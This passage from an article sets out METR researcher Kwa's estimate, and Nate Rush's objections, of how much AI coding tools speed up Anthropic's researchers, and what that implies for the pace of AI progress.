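He then varied how easily code can replace other research work, and the answer stayed between 2.75x and 2.91x. If code is of little use without other work, researchers would spend less time coding and much more on everything else, so to merge eight times as much code they would have to write it about 23 times as fast. If code can readily replace other work, they would spend most of their time coding and would need to write code only about five times as fast. The two cases give nearly the same answer because 8 is close to $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the rise in code were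 very different, the answer would depend much more on how easily code can replace other work.

The answer also depends on $\beta$, which Kwa says he is quite unsure about. The simple formula gives exactly 2x if researchers used to spend a third of their time on code, and 1.7x if they spent a quarter.

Kwa's other main assumption is that a line of code is worth as much as it was before AI. When he allowed for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code, his estimate fell to between 2.3x and 2.7x. He also considered whether AI writes longer code. In METR's first trial, the ten programmers with usable data added about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, although the true figure could be anywhere from 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code were 1.8 times as long as it used to be, the uplift would be about 2x.

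Kwa doubts that longer code explains most of the rise, because AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level at that point, and it more than tripled over the next two quarters. His central estimate is an uplift of around 2.5x. He assumes that AI helps only with code, so the true figure would be higher if it also helps with other work.

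### The disagreement inside METR

Nate Rush, who helped lead METR's first trial, commented on a draft of Kwa's note. He agreed that an uplift of 2x was plausible, but thought Kwa had drawn too much from a single number. Rush suggested that AI might make code 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. Anthropic would then have only

$$\frac{8}{1.5 \times 2} \approx 2.7$$

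times as much useful code, and Kwa's formula would give an uplift of about 1.6x.

Rush also questioned which people the figure covers. The 8x is an average over everyone who had contributed code in the past year, so a few very heavy users could account for much of it. If all contributors used to write the same amount, and now nine in ten write twice as much while the tenth writes 62 times as much, the average rise in code is still 8x. But the average uplift is about 2.1x instead of 2.8x, because under the formula each further increase in one person's code adds less uplift.

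Kwa's calculation also assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. He concedes that they may write extra code because it has become fun, and he cites the misjudgments in METR's first trial as a reason for doubt. I find Rush's objection stronger on the size of the uplift, but it still leaves little doubt that the uplift is well above 1x.

Rush's numbers are guesses, but they are no less plausible than Kwa's assumptions, so the code count alone can't show whether the uplift is above or below 2x.

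### Why the gap matters for AI research

Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of its AI progress as a threshold, so it matters which of these figures people believe. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI coding tools don't increase. Kwa uses a formula suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speedup in progress is

$$(\text{researcher uplift})^{0.55} \times (\text{increase in computing power})^{0.45}.$$

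With computing power held fixed, researchers would need an uplift of about 3.5x to double the pace of progress.

In the first quarter of 2026, just before the Mythos Preview card came out, Anthropic's code output per person was 5.8 times the old level. Under Kwa's simple model, this corresponds to a researcher uplift of 2.4x, which Greenblatt's formula converts to 1.6 times the pace of progress. That pace is compatible with Anthropic's finding, but the staff's median estimate of 4x would imply 2.1 times the pace, which is too high to be compatible. If the formula is roughly right, the staff either overestimated their gains or were thinking of something narrower than their total contribution to research.

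Anthropic would therefore be past the threshold judging by the staff survey, but some way below it judging by the code count. Being below it is not necessarily reassuring. Kwa points out that computing power is tripling every year, which by the same formula speeds up progress about 1.6 times a year even if AI gives researchers no further help.

Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The code count, the staff survey and the finding on overall progress all come from Anthropic, which has not published the method behind the finding on overall progress. Kwa thinks the company's internal data could resolve at least part of the disagreement. For example, records of the time researchers now spend on code would show whether it has become a bottleneck, and a sample of old and new code that does similar jobs would show how much longer AI has made the code.
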